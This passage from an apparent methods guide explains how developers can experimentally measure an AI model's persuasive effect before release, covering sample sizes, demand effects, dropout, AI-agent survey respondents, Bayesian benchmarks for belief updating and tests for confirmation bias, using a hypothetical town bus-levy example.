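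The analysis has to reflect the sampling. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) includes a random intercept for each policy issue, which lets average ratings differ between issues. Adding a random slope lets the effect of the message differ too, and usually widens the interval. If there are only a few issues, the developer can instead drop each one in turn and recalculate the effect. In the second petition experiment, the effect on signing remained when each of the eight petitions was dropped in turn, so it did not depend on any single petition.

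### How many people to recruit

The number of people needed in each group is:

n per group = 15.7 × variance × (1 − r²) ÷ difference²

Here the variance is the square of the standard deviation of the ratings, and the difference is the smallest effect the developer wants to detect. The 15.7 comes from two conventional choices, a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 per cent of experiments to reach that threshold, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 from zero. Squaring 2.80 and doubling the result, because both groups contribute chance variation, gives 15.7.

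The levy ratings have a standard deviation of 25, so their variance is 625. With r = 0.8, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 141 residents per group, and detecting 1 point takes about 3,530. Without the first rating, the figures are about 392 and 9,810. If asking for a rating first shrinks the 5-point effect to 4, the developer needs about 221 residents per group, still far fewer than 392.

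Many experiments have enough participants to show that a model persuades but too few to show whether tailoring helps. In the 2025 political experiments, tailoring added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect. Detecting a difference that small on the levy scale would take about 19,100 residents in each of the tailored and generic groups. Comparing effects between subgroups also requires a large sample. If drivers and bus users each make up half the sample, detecting a 5-point difference between their two effects takes four times as many people as detecting a 5-point effect overall.

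The difference in the formula should be the smallest one that would affect the release decision. Taking it from an earlier study is risky because that study's effect may be exaggerated or may come from a different comparison. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* based its sample size on a debate experiment in which GPT-4 with access to personal information had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than human opponents without it, which converts to about 0.33 standard deviations. But the paper compared models at different stages of training, where there was no particular reason to expect the same figure.

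It found no difference between GPT-4's tailored texts and neutral text, with an estimate of −0.01 standard deviations. Each of its five groups had about 167 people, so the 95 per cent interval extends roughly 0.2 standard deviations either way. The levy effect of 5 points is also 0.2 standard deviations, so this result can barely rule out an effect of that size.

The formula assumes complete answers and one fixed set of messages. If the developer expects 15 per cent of residents to drop out, it must recruit about 166 per group to get 141 completed answers in each. Variation between messages and issues adds uncertainty that the developer can reduce only by testing more of both.

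### Participants who guess the purpose

A demand effect could still distort the levy result, because a text arguing for the levy makes the study's purpose more obvious than an unrelated text does.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this fear by repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the experimental effects. Even when some participants were also offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, the effects changed in only some of the experiments.

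The participants may not have read the hypothesis carefully. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, raises this possibility. If they didn't, the result may not carry over to conversations, which demand more attention than a paragraph in a questionnaire.

People can respond to a strong enough hint. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) ran 11 standard economic tasks with about 19,000 participants. They told some participants that they were expected to do more than they normally would, and others that they were expected to do less. These weak hints shifted behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. Stronger hints, which told participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less, shifted it by 0.6.

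The developer can use the weak hints to bound the levy effect. Within each group, the researchers tell a random third of residents that they expect higher support than usual, and tell another third that they expect lower support. The levy readers might average 56 with the upward hint and 54 with the downward one, while the control group averages 51 and 49. The lowest plausible effect is 3 points (54 − 51), which compares levy readers given the downward hint with controls given the upward one. The highest is 7 points (56 − 49), from the opposite pairing. These bounds assume that the deliberate hints are at least as strong as any the study gives by accident, and that people don't defy them.

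Other evidence suggests that demand rarely creates an effect where none exists. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) gave strong hints in opposite directions to the two sides of four classic comparisons. The hints did not eliminate or reverse an effect in laboratory samples or in samples recruited online through Prolific and MTurk. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough. However, most of these experiments used economic tasks, so the findings may not carry over to questions about supporting a levy, which participants can answer without consequences.

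Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them can reduce its effect on them, whereas demand effects inflate it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, with 1,500 participants, found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion by 6.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale, while labelling the chatbot as AI had almost no effect. A consent form could easily reveal both the chatbot's persuasive purpose and, separately, the result the researcher hopes to find. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a related precaution by randomly showing some people a general warning before they talked with a persuasive model.

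The levy residents should therefore know as much about the messages as people would in the use that concerns the developer. If the concern is covert persuasion, a consent form that announces an attempt to change people's minds will make the model look safer than it is. If an ethics board approves, the form can instead describe a study of local issues, with a full explanation afterwards.

The developer can also add questions to detect whether participants are answering to please the researchers. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) checked whether participants whose policy views had shifted also exaggerated their turnout or attendance at protests, and found that they did not. It also used official voting records to identify the 28 per cent of participants who said they had voted but hadn't. An effect that appears only among participants who misreport their behaviour in this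 way would be suspect.

### People who leave partway through

Dropout can bias the immediate rating as well as a follow-up, because participants are more likely to abandon a long argument with a chatbot than a short text. Suppose half the residents are opponents who start at 30, half are supporters who start at 66, and the levy conversation has no effect. If 30 per cent of the opponents in the levy group leave and nobody else does, the remaining members average 51.2, compared with 48 in the control group. The developer would wrongly attribute the 3.2-point difference to the conversation.

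Adjusting for the first rating would remove the error in this example, but not if the leavers differed only in being harder to persuade.

The developer can prevent some dropout from biasing the comparison. The developer can take the first rating and explain what a chat involves before assigning anyone to a group, so that people who don't want to chat leave before they can affect the results. Giving the control group a neutral chat of similar length makes the task equally demanding for both groups. Paying people the same if they stop early but still answer the final question also helps, because the developer can then include them in the analysis.

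Excluding people after assignment can make the groups differ again. The AI literacy study required conversations of at least three exchanges. If an evaluator dropped everyone who had a shorter conversation, the levy group would lose its most impatient opponents, while the neutral-chat group might not. Excluding people who fail attention checks after the message carries the same risk. It is safer to analyse everyone assigned and compare completion rates and first ratings between the groups. If completion rates differ, the developer can calculate Lee bounds.

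### Respondents who are AI agents or use AI

Some participants in an online experiment may be programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys coherently and passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks. The study showed that such an agent could evade detection, but did not measure how many were already taking surveys.

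The best estimate is that few online survey respondents are AI agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* used software to check 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms for signs of an automated browser. It flagged 11 to 16 per cent of respondents on Amazon's MTurk, but 1 per cent or fewer on each of the other platforms. The flagged answers looked more like those of older, simpler bots than those of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, developed the detection tool and funded the study.

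Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that Westwood overstates the danger by treating different risks as one. But the low estimate depends on the detector recognising agents it has never been tested on, and ordinary quality checks are little help if it misses them. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says in *AI agent debate* that real language-model agents scored at or above the human average on most of the survey's quality measures.

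Human participants who get help from a chatbot are a separate and probably larger problem. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory ran studies in which up to 45 per cent of submissions contained answers evidently written with AI. Responses can also look automated without involving AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research that traced apparent bots to people abroad with limited English who were taking surveys for money.

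Random assignment spreads AI agents among the participants evenly across groups, so they cannot create an effect unless they react to the message. Agents that ignore it dilute the effect. If 16 per cent of participants are agents, a true effect of 5 points among humans becomes 4.2, and if 1 per cent are, it becomes 4.95. Agents that react could inflate the result. If the 16 per cent each moved by 20 points, the measured effect would be 7.4.

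Experiments on tailored messages are especially vulnerable to AI-written answers. A resident who lets a chatbot explain why they oppose the levy may submit a plausible complaint about council waste when their real worry is the cost. The model then tailors its message to a concern the resident does not have, which would weaken the measured effect of tailoring even if the resident read the message carefully and rated it honestly.

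Screening for AI-written answers can help, but the share of flagged participants who are honest depends on how common AI use is. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that its test wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of honest answers. If 100 of 10,000 participants use AI and the test catches 90 of them, it also flags about 59 honest people, who make up four in ten of those flagged. The developer should therefore screen before random assignment, so that removing honest people shrinks the sample but does not unbalance the groups. Interviewing a small random sample by video would also help check who is taking part.

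### Common faults and remedies

| Fault | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No randomised control group | Ratings rise, but nobody knows how much they would have risen anyway | Randomly assign some people to an unrelated text or chat |
| Benchmark from another study | The comparison changes when the evaluator reweights the samples | Include the human message or fact sheet as a group in the same experiment |
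| A technical failure in one group | Blank pages or implausibly short reading times | Try out every version first and record what each person saw |
| First rating shrinks the effect | The effect is larger among people who skipped the first rating | Randomly omit the first rating for some people, especially in large studies |
| Each person reads both texts on one issue | The effect is much smaller in the second round | Analyse the first round alone |
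| One message or issue stands for the whole model | The interval is narrow, but the result changes when one issue is dropped | Sample many messages and issues, and let the effect vary between them |
| Too few participants | The interval includes both zero and an effect large enough to matter | Plan for the smallest difference that would change the decision |
| Demand effect | The effect depends on what people hear about the study's purpose | Use opposing hints to bound the effect, and measure a real action |
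| Unequal dropout | Completion rates or finishers' first ratings differ between groups | Assign people late, match the length of the tasks, analyse everyone assigned and calculate bounds |
| AI agents or AI-written answers | Automated browsers, pasted text or answers in a chatbot's style | Screen before assignment and choose platforms with low measured rates |

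## Comparing belief change with a Bayesian benchmark

A randomised experiment can show that the levy messages changed what residents believe, but not whether the evidence in the messages justified the change. Residents move too far if they go from 30 to 70 per cent confident after reading one anecdote, and not far enough if they stay at 30 after reading about a careful trial. Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.8 points, which was the right direction if the theories were false, but that figure cannot show whether the facts people heard justified a fall of 5 points or 50.

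In a belief-updating experiment, researchers ask people how probable they think a claim is before and after a message, then compare the change with the one Bayes' rule prescribes for the same evidence. In the levy case, the claim is that average bus waits would fall by at least five minutes within two years.

### Updating in log-odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence:

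P(claim given evidence) = P(evidence if the claim is true) × P(claim) ÷ P(evidence)

The rule also gives the probability that the claim is false. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels P(evidence) and leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

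log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

A resident who gives the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true has prior odds of 0.43. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.86, which is a probability of 46 per cent. The same update in natural log-odds is −0.847 + 0.693 = −0.154. If the resident reports 38 per cent instead, their log-odds are −0.490, so they have moved by 0.357, about half of the 0.693 that the evidence warranted.

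Percentage points are a poor measure of how strongly people respond to evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should move one resident's belief from 50 to 60 per cent and another's from 90 to 93. An evaluator who compared these changes in points would conclude that the message worked about three times as well on the undecided resident, although both residents gave the evidence the same weight.

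Applying Bayes' rule to the group's average belief causes a related error, so the benchmark has to be calculated for each person and then averaged. If half the residents start at 10 per cent and half at 90, their average is 50, and a likelihood ratio of 1.5 appears to justify a new average of 60. But the two halves should move to 14 and 93 per cent, for an average of 54.

Log-odds, however, magnify small differences near certainty. The step from 98 to 99 per cent is about as large as the step from 33 to 50, so a little rounding by very confident people can dominate the results. Answers of 0 and 100 per cent have infinite log-odds, so an evaluator can replace them with 1 and 99, then check whether the conclusion holds with other replacement values.

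### Separate weights for the prior and the evidence

People can go wrong in how they use the evidence and in how they use their prior. In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a regression that gives each its own weight:

log posterior odds = a + α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio + error

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has α = 1, β = 1 and a = 0. A value of a above zero means that people drift towards the claim whatever the evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, list the standard readings of the two weights. For a resident with a 10 per cent prior who receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, the weights have these consequences:

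| Weight on prior (α) | Weight on evidence (β) | Resident's posterior | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Bayesian |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | Infers too little from the evidence |
| 1 | 2 | 90% | Infers too much from the evidence |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | Neglects the prior |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | Puts too much weight on the prior |

The resident in the last row seems to have ignored the message, but gave the evidence its full weight and exaggerated their original doubt. One person's answers cannot separate these explanations. The resident who went from 30 to 38 per cent might have α = 1 and β = 0.52, or β = 1 and α = 1.40. To estimate both weights, an experiment needs people with different priors and evidence of different strengths, preferably assigned at random. (Whether people weigh welcome evidence more heavily than unwelcome evidence is a further question, which needs its own test.)

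Researchers have mostly estimated these weights with evidence whose strength they can calculate. In a 1968 example from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one urn holds 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70 or 80 per cent. The likelihood ratio is about 30, so the correct answer is 97 per cent. An answer of 75 per cent corresponds to a β of about one third.

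Careless first answers can produce a false finding that people neglect their priors. If a fifth of the variance in reported prior log-odds is random error, a true α of 1 will appear as 0.8. Asking about the prior in two different ways allows a correction if the errors in the two answers are unrelated, because one answer can then serve as an instrument for the other.

### Getting honest probabilities

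All these calculations assume that people report the numbers they believe. Experimenters often pay for accuracy to encourage this, but a payment rule can make reports less truthful.

Under the binarized scoring rule, a popular method among economists, a participant who reports probability q wins a prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. A participant whose true belief is p maximizes their expected chance of winning by reporting q = p. Someone who believes the event is 80 per cent likely and reports 80 per cent expects to win 84 per cent of the time.

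Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule by telling students the chance that a red urn had been selected, for example eight in ten, and asking them to report that chance. When students could see how each answer would affect their chances of winning, 41.5 per cent of their reports were wrong. When the experimenters told them only that accurate answers gave the best chance of winning, 21.7 per cent were wrong. For chances other than 50 per cent, the error rates were 52.8 and 20.3 per cent respectively.

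Many of the wrong answers were closer to 50 per cent than the truth was. The payoffs shown on the screen make such answers tempting, because someone who believes 80 per cent but reports 70 gives up only 1 percentage point of their overall chance of winning and raises their chance from 36 to 51 per cent if the unlikely event happens. In another group, Danz and colleagues revealed the payoffs gradually through feedback, and the share of wrong answers rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

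This distortion is serious in a belief-updating experiment because it looks like underuse of evidence. Suppose a resident's belief moves from 20 to 33 per cent, as a likelihood ratio of 2 warrants, but the resident shades both answers a third of the way towards 50. The reported beliefs are then 30 and 39 per cent, and the resident appears to have used little more than half the evidence. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a review by the same three economists (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest answers.

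Economists face many of the same problems when they give people facts and measure how their beliefs change. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews this work and recommends how to measure beliefs. Haaland and colleagues favour telling people simply that honest answers are in their interest, and showing the formula to anyone who asks. In the experiment by Danz and colleagues, only one of the 60 students who did not see the formula asked for it.

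Paying for accurate answers seems to matter most for politically charged facts. Haaland and colleagues found several studies in which payment narrowed the gap between the answers of the parties' supporters. It can also tempt people to look up the answer. The developer cannot pay promptly for accuracy about the levy claim anyway, since nobody will know the answer for two years.

Their other advice applies whether or not participants are paid. It is better to have participants give a numerical probability than choose a label such as "quite likely", which people interpret differently. Many people find probabilities hard, and a visual scale helps. If the message contains a number, some people will repeat it without having changed their minds, so the developer should also ask a question on another scale. A message about waiting times may also change beliefs about the levy's cost, so the developer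 should measure those too.

Control group members should answer both times here too. Their log likelihood ratio in Grether's regression is zero because the unrelated text contains no evidence about buses.

### Why a persuasive message has no known likelihood ratio

Anyone can calculate the strength of the evidence from chips drawn from an urn, but the strength of the evidence in a persuasive message depends on how the writer chose what to include, which the reader usually cannot see.

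Suppose a message about a levy cites one nearby town where extra buses cut waits by six minutes. Suppose also that four in five comparable towns would have had such a success if the claim about the levy were true, and two in five if it were false. If the model picked the town at random, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2. But if the model searched forty towns for a success, it would almost certainly have found one whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio is close to 1. A resident who gave the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true should therefore move to 46 per cent if the town was picked at random, but stay close to 30 if the model searched for a success.

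A model instructed to persuade is much more likely to have searched for a success. A resident who assumes that the town is typical and moves to 46 per cent has calculated correctly, but the message has still misled them. The evaluator must therefore decide whether to base the benchmark on what the resident knew or on what the developer knows about how the model wrote the message. The first option tests the resident's reasoning, but a release decision usually depends on the second, which tests whether the model moved people further than its evidence justified.

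Tailoring makes the benchmark harder to calculate because each resident receives different arguments and may need a separate likelihood ratio. Evidence also accumulates over a conversation, and two arguments that rest on the same study should not be counted as independent evidence.

Many information experiments avoid the likelihood ratio by reporting a learning rate, which is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the figure in the message, as a share of the gap between the two. A resident who guesses that the levy would cost £60, sees an official estimate of £40 and revises their guess to £54 has a learning rate of 0.3. Haaland and colleagues cite an experiment on beliefs about the chance of a recession in which the rate was 0.32 after people saw a professional forecast and 0.13 two weeks later.

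A low learning rate does not mean that people underused the information. If a person's uncertainty and the forecast's errors both follow a normal distribution, the correct rate is:

variance of the person's prior ÷ (variance of the prior + variance of the forecast's errors)

A learning rate of 0.32 could be right for someone who is already fairly sure or who sees an unreliable forecast. The rate shows how much people moved, but judging whether they moved by the right amount requires the same missing information about the strength of the evidence.

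### Signals of stated accuracy

One remedy is to put evidence of known strength inside the message. The developer picks claims with known answers, such as whether waiting times fell in another town last year. For each resident, a computer selects the correct verdict with probability two-thirds and the wrong one otherwise, and the resident knows these probabilities. A verdict that waiting times fell then has a likelihood ratio of 2, because it is twice as probable if they fell as if they did not.

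The developer can show some residents the verdict alone and others a tailored message containing it. Residents who start at 30 per cent should reach 46 in both groups. If the verdict alone takes them to 42 and the message takes them to 55, the model's wording has moved them 9 points further than the evidence warrants. This conclusion holds only if the message adds no other relevant facts, so someone has to check the messages and remove any that do.

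Of the three remedies, only this one fixes the correct answer for each person in advance, but it makes the task unusual. Haaland and colleagues call such treatments more artificial than ordinary information and warn that they give people more room to believe what suits them. Some residents may also doubt the stated accuracy.

Results from one strength of evidence may not apply to another. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A developer who tested only verdicts with 90 per cent accuracy might conclude that people are too cautious, and miss that they overreact to the weak arguments that fill most persuasive messages. Testing several levels of accuracy, such as 55,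 67 and 90 per cent, guards against this mistake.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used a similar design with text from a real model. They asked 192 people for probabilities on the answers to difficult questions, before and after a conversation with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 per cent of the questions. If participants had known that figure and seen only the model's answer, the likelihood ratio would have been 3, enough to move someone from 50 to 75 per cent. But the researchers told them only that the model was right most of the time, and the conversations added arguments of unknown strength. Readers can therefore tell from the study whether people moved towards the right answer, but not whether they moved by the right amount.

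*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) uses a design that does not require stating how accurate the verdict is. Each person gives a median guess, a number that they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. A source then tells them that the true figure is higher or lower than their guess. By the person's own beliefs, a truthful source and a lying one are equally likely to send either message, so a Bayesian should not change their view of whether the source is truthful, and any change is an error. However, the design tests trust in the source and cannot show how far belief in the claim should move.

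### Calibration on neutral readers

The developer can ask people from a distant city, who have no stake in the levy, to judge the evidence in messages as the model would really write them. They could read each message and estimate how much more probable its facts are if the claim is true than if it is false. Alternatively, they could start from a 50 per cent prior, so that their posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio.

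Cheng and colleagues show how to do this for many texts. They divided criminal trial transcripts from London's Old Bailey into separate pieces of evidence, and had a language model label how strongly each supported guilt and which overlapped. Crowdworkers' judgments agreed closely with the labels. They wanted to train models that imitate different ways of updating beliefs, but the same labelling could be applied to levy messages.

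A benchmark calibrated on ordinary, neutral readers can usefully show that residents changed their beliefs more than such readers would, but not how much they should have changed them. The neutral readers may be wrong themselves. If they use only half the evidence in a message, a resident who does the same will appear perfectly Bayesian. And if a misleading statistic fools them, a resident who is also fooled will appear correct.

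Experts who check the facts and know how the model selected those facts are a better source. They will rarely agree on one likelihood ratio, so the developer should use a range for the benchmark that reflects their disagreement. If transport analysts put the ratio between 1.5 and 3, a resident who starts at 30 per cent should end between 39 and 56 per cent. A group that ends at 70 per cent has clearly overreacted, but one that ends at 50 per cent might have moved too far, too little or by the right amount.

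### A test that needs only the path of beliefs

It is sometimes possible to detect faulty updating without knowing anything about the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the fact that a Bayesian who keeps changing their mind must, on average, be becoming more certain. They compare two quantities:

movement = sum of the squared changes in belief

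uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

For a Bayesian with an accurate prior, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. For any single step from p to p′, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). A Bayesian cannot expect to revise their belief in a predictable direction, so p − p′ averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

For example, a resident might hold a belief at 30 per cent before seeing a verdict that is right two-thirds of the time. The verdict has a 43 per cent chance of being favourable, which would raise the belief to 46 per cent. An unfavourable verdict would lower it to 18 per cent. On average, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.020. People who overreact to evidence or neglect their priors show more movement than this, and people who underreact or give their priors too much weight show less.

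Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events and could update their probabilities over time. Movement was 20 per cent greater than uncertainty reduction. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second, so the excess was partly a stable trait.

The test has a serious limitation for persuasion because the equality is an average over all the evidence a person might receive, including evidence against the claim, and a persuasive model supplies only one side. A resident who correctly moves from 30 to 46 per cent after a favourable verdict has become less certain, so judged on that change alone they seem to have moved too much, while one who correctly moves from 70 to 82 per cent seems to have moved too little. The result of a one-sided experiment would therefore depend on where people started rather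 than on how well they reasoned. To avoid this, the developer would need to use many claims and randomly assign the model to argue for or against each one.

The test also needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3. A step from 30 to 46 per cent contributes 0.026, so the developer would need about 115 such steps. Steps that start at 50 per cent contribute nothing to the test, because 2p − 1 is zero. Someone who ignores every message passes, since they show neither movement nor uncertainty reduction.

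Random error in the answers pushes the result towards overreaction. If each answer is typically off by 10 points, the expected gap between movement and uncertainty reduction rises by 2 × 0.1², or 0.02. In the levy example, that would make a perfect Bayesian appear to move twice as much as they should.

The path test therefore works better for long conversations on many subjects, where the developer can record a probability after each exchange, than for one-off messages, which have a single step. For the levy messages, expert ranges are more practical, and the developer can use signals with a stated accuracy to check whether the model's wording makes people overreact.

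### Values, preferences and reminders

The benchmark does not apply to support for the levy, because support is not a probability, even though it is also rated from 0 to 100. If a message convinces someone that people without cars deserve better transport, and their support rises from 30 to 60, a likelihood ratio cannot be used to calculate that it should have risen only to 45, for example. The benchmark also does not apply to a vague claim, such as that the levy would make the town a better place, unless the developer first defines "better".

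A developer also cannot infer a change in support from a change in factual belief. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment in which information about social mobility raised people's estimate of the chance of remaining in the poorest fifth by 9.7 percentage points but had essentially no average effect on the policies they favoured. In another experiment, evidence about the labour-market effects of low-skilled immigration shifted beliefs by 0.17 standard deviations and support for such immigration by 0.14.

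Even for factual claims, a message can reasonably change someone's mind without giving them new evidence. Bayes' rule assumes that people have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. A resident may know the current timetable and that the levy would pay for twice as many buses, but never have worked out how this would change their wait. If the message includes that calculation, the strict benchmark counts any resulting change in belief as overreaction. Experts who rate the messages should mark such passages separately so that the developer does not mistake a helpful explanation for manipulation.

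The benchmark therefore doesn't apply to the developer's primary outcome, support for the levy. To use the benchmark, the developer has to ask the question about bus waits before and after the message, as a secondary outcome, and report that result separately from support for the levy.

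## Testing for confirmation bias

Grether's regression gives welcome and unwelcome evidence the same weight, but real readers may treat them differently. If a levy supporter moves from 60 to 70 after reading the model's message while an opponent stays at 20, the obvious explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs.

The developer needs to know whether that explanation is right, because a model that only strengthens existing views would push the town's two sides further apart, while one that changes opponents' minds could decide the vote.

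The definition covers three behaviours. Residents might open only the messages that agree with them. They might read an unwelcome message but judge it badly argued. Or they might change their belief too little in response, whatever they think of the message's quality. Each behaviour needs its own test, because people who show one do not always show the others.

### Choosing, judging and weighing

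In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) looked for all three in two experiments with 262 students on introductory politics courses. They used the issues of affirmative action and gun control, and instructed students to be even-handed.

To study which arguments people choose to read, the researchers put 16 hidden arguments on a screen, labelled each with the group it came from, such as the National Rifle Association (NRA), and let students open eight. The students who knew most about politics chose like-minded groups 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The gun-control opponents among them opened about six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

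A student might open the NRA's argument because they expect to agree with it or because they trust the NRA's facts, and the labels don't show which. With AI-written messages, the developer can hold the source constant. The model writes 16 messages about a levy in eight pairs, one for and one against on each subject, such as bus waits or household cost. Residents see only each message's subject and side, know that the same model wrote them all, and choose eight to open. Someone who didn't care about the side would open about four messages in favour.

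Taber and Lodge had students rate the strength of eight arguments, four on each side of an issue. Students generally rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger, and this was clearest among those with more knowledge or stronger opinions. These students also spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on arguments they disagreed with. When the researchers asked for their thoughts, students mostly wrote objections to the arguments they disagreed with.

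A developer can test judgement more strictly by keeping the text the same and reversing the result. The model describes a trial of extra buses in another town, and the computer randomly decides whether waits fell or rose by six minutes. Residents then rate how well the researchers ran the trial. If opponents of the levy think less of the method when waits fell, the conclusion has affected their view of the method. (The developer has to tell them afterwards that the trial was invented.)

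Researchers can also randomize the source label. *Partisan Motivated Reasoning and Misinformation in the Media* describes an experiment that showed people a true or false news excerpt attributed to CNN, Fox News or no source. People did not blindly judge the excerpt by its source, whatever their party.

Weighing is the hardest of the three to test. Taber and Lodge regressed students' attitude scores after reading arguments on their scores before. A slope above 1 means the two sides moved further apart. Among the most knowledgeable third of students who rated affirmative-action arguments, the slope was 1.27. But every student saw arguments from both sides, so nobody knows how far their attitudes would have spread if they had only thought about the issue for the same time.

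### The search for backlash

The same gap weakens the most famous study of the subject. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) recruited 48 Stanford students, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the reverse. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.2 points more convincing than the other, and opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. Supporters reported that their views had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

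The ratings are good evidence that people judge studies more favourably when the findings support their views. The evidence for polarisation is much weaker, because all the students read the same mixed evidence and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts of how their views had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) reports that real polarisation after mixed evidence occurs, but infrequently. Some of what looks like polarisation is people with no firm view adopting a moderate one.

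Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, supplied the missing comparison by randomly assigning people to different information and estimating the effects separately for supporters and opponents. They define backlash as an effect in the opposite direction to the information, as when evidence for a policy leaves a person less favourable to it than they would have been without that evidence.

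Guess and Coppock ran three experiments. One, conducted soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, had 2,122 American participants. About two-thirds of them saw charts about gun control, and the rest saw no information. In the other two experiments, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage and 686 read about the death penalty, according to the corrected counts in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the information and 11 were statistically significant. None of the experiments showed backlash.

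The death penalty experiment used updated versions of the 1979 materials but varied the mix of evidence, from two studies finding deterrence to two finding the opposite. Going from one extreme to the other shifted belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents, but shifted support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

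One group in this experiment read one study of each kind, as the Stanford students had, and responded as those students did. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing and reported becoming more extreme. But comparisons between randomly assigned groups showed that both sides shifted their views in the direction of the evidence. People can think poorly of a study and still be influenced by it, as the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green had pointed out in 1999.

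These results do not rule out backlash, because an average effect in the right direction can hide a minority who moved the other way. A wider spread of opinions would not prove backlash either, since effects that all ran in the right direction but differed in size could also cause it. A developer who finds no backlash on average among levy opponents can say that it is not typical of them, but some opponents may still have reacted against the message.

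### Extreme views and regression to the mean

Comparing supporters with opponents creates a trap, because people who give extreme first ratings tend to give less extreme second ones whatever they read. If the average stays at 48, the spread stays the same and the two ratings have a correlation of r, the expected second rating without any message is:

expected second rating = 48 + r × (first rating − 48)

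Suppose r is 0.8 and the levy message raises everyone's support by exactly 5 points.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 10 | 90 |
| Second rating after the unrelated text | 17.6 | 81.6 |
| Second rating after the levy message | 22.6 | 86.6 |
| Before-and-after change with the levy message | +12.6 | −3.4 |
| Difference from the subgroup's own controls | +5 | +5 |

Each subgroup needs its own controls, people with similar first ratings whom the computer assigned to the unrelated text. Judged only by their before-and-after changes, opponents would seem highly persuadable, and supporters would seem to react against messages they agree with. Subtracting the average change in the whole control group wouldn't correct this, because the rises among opponents and the falls among supporters cancel out in that average.

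The same effect can hide polarisation. It pulls the slope in Taber and Lodge's regression below 1, so it cannot explain the slopes above 1 that they found. Taber and Lodge also reduced it by measuring attitudes with six questions instead of one, which makes extreme scores less likely to be due to chance.

### Why two rational people can react differently

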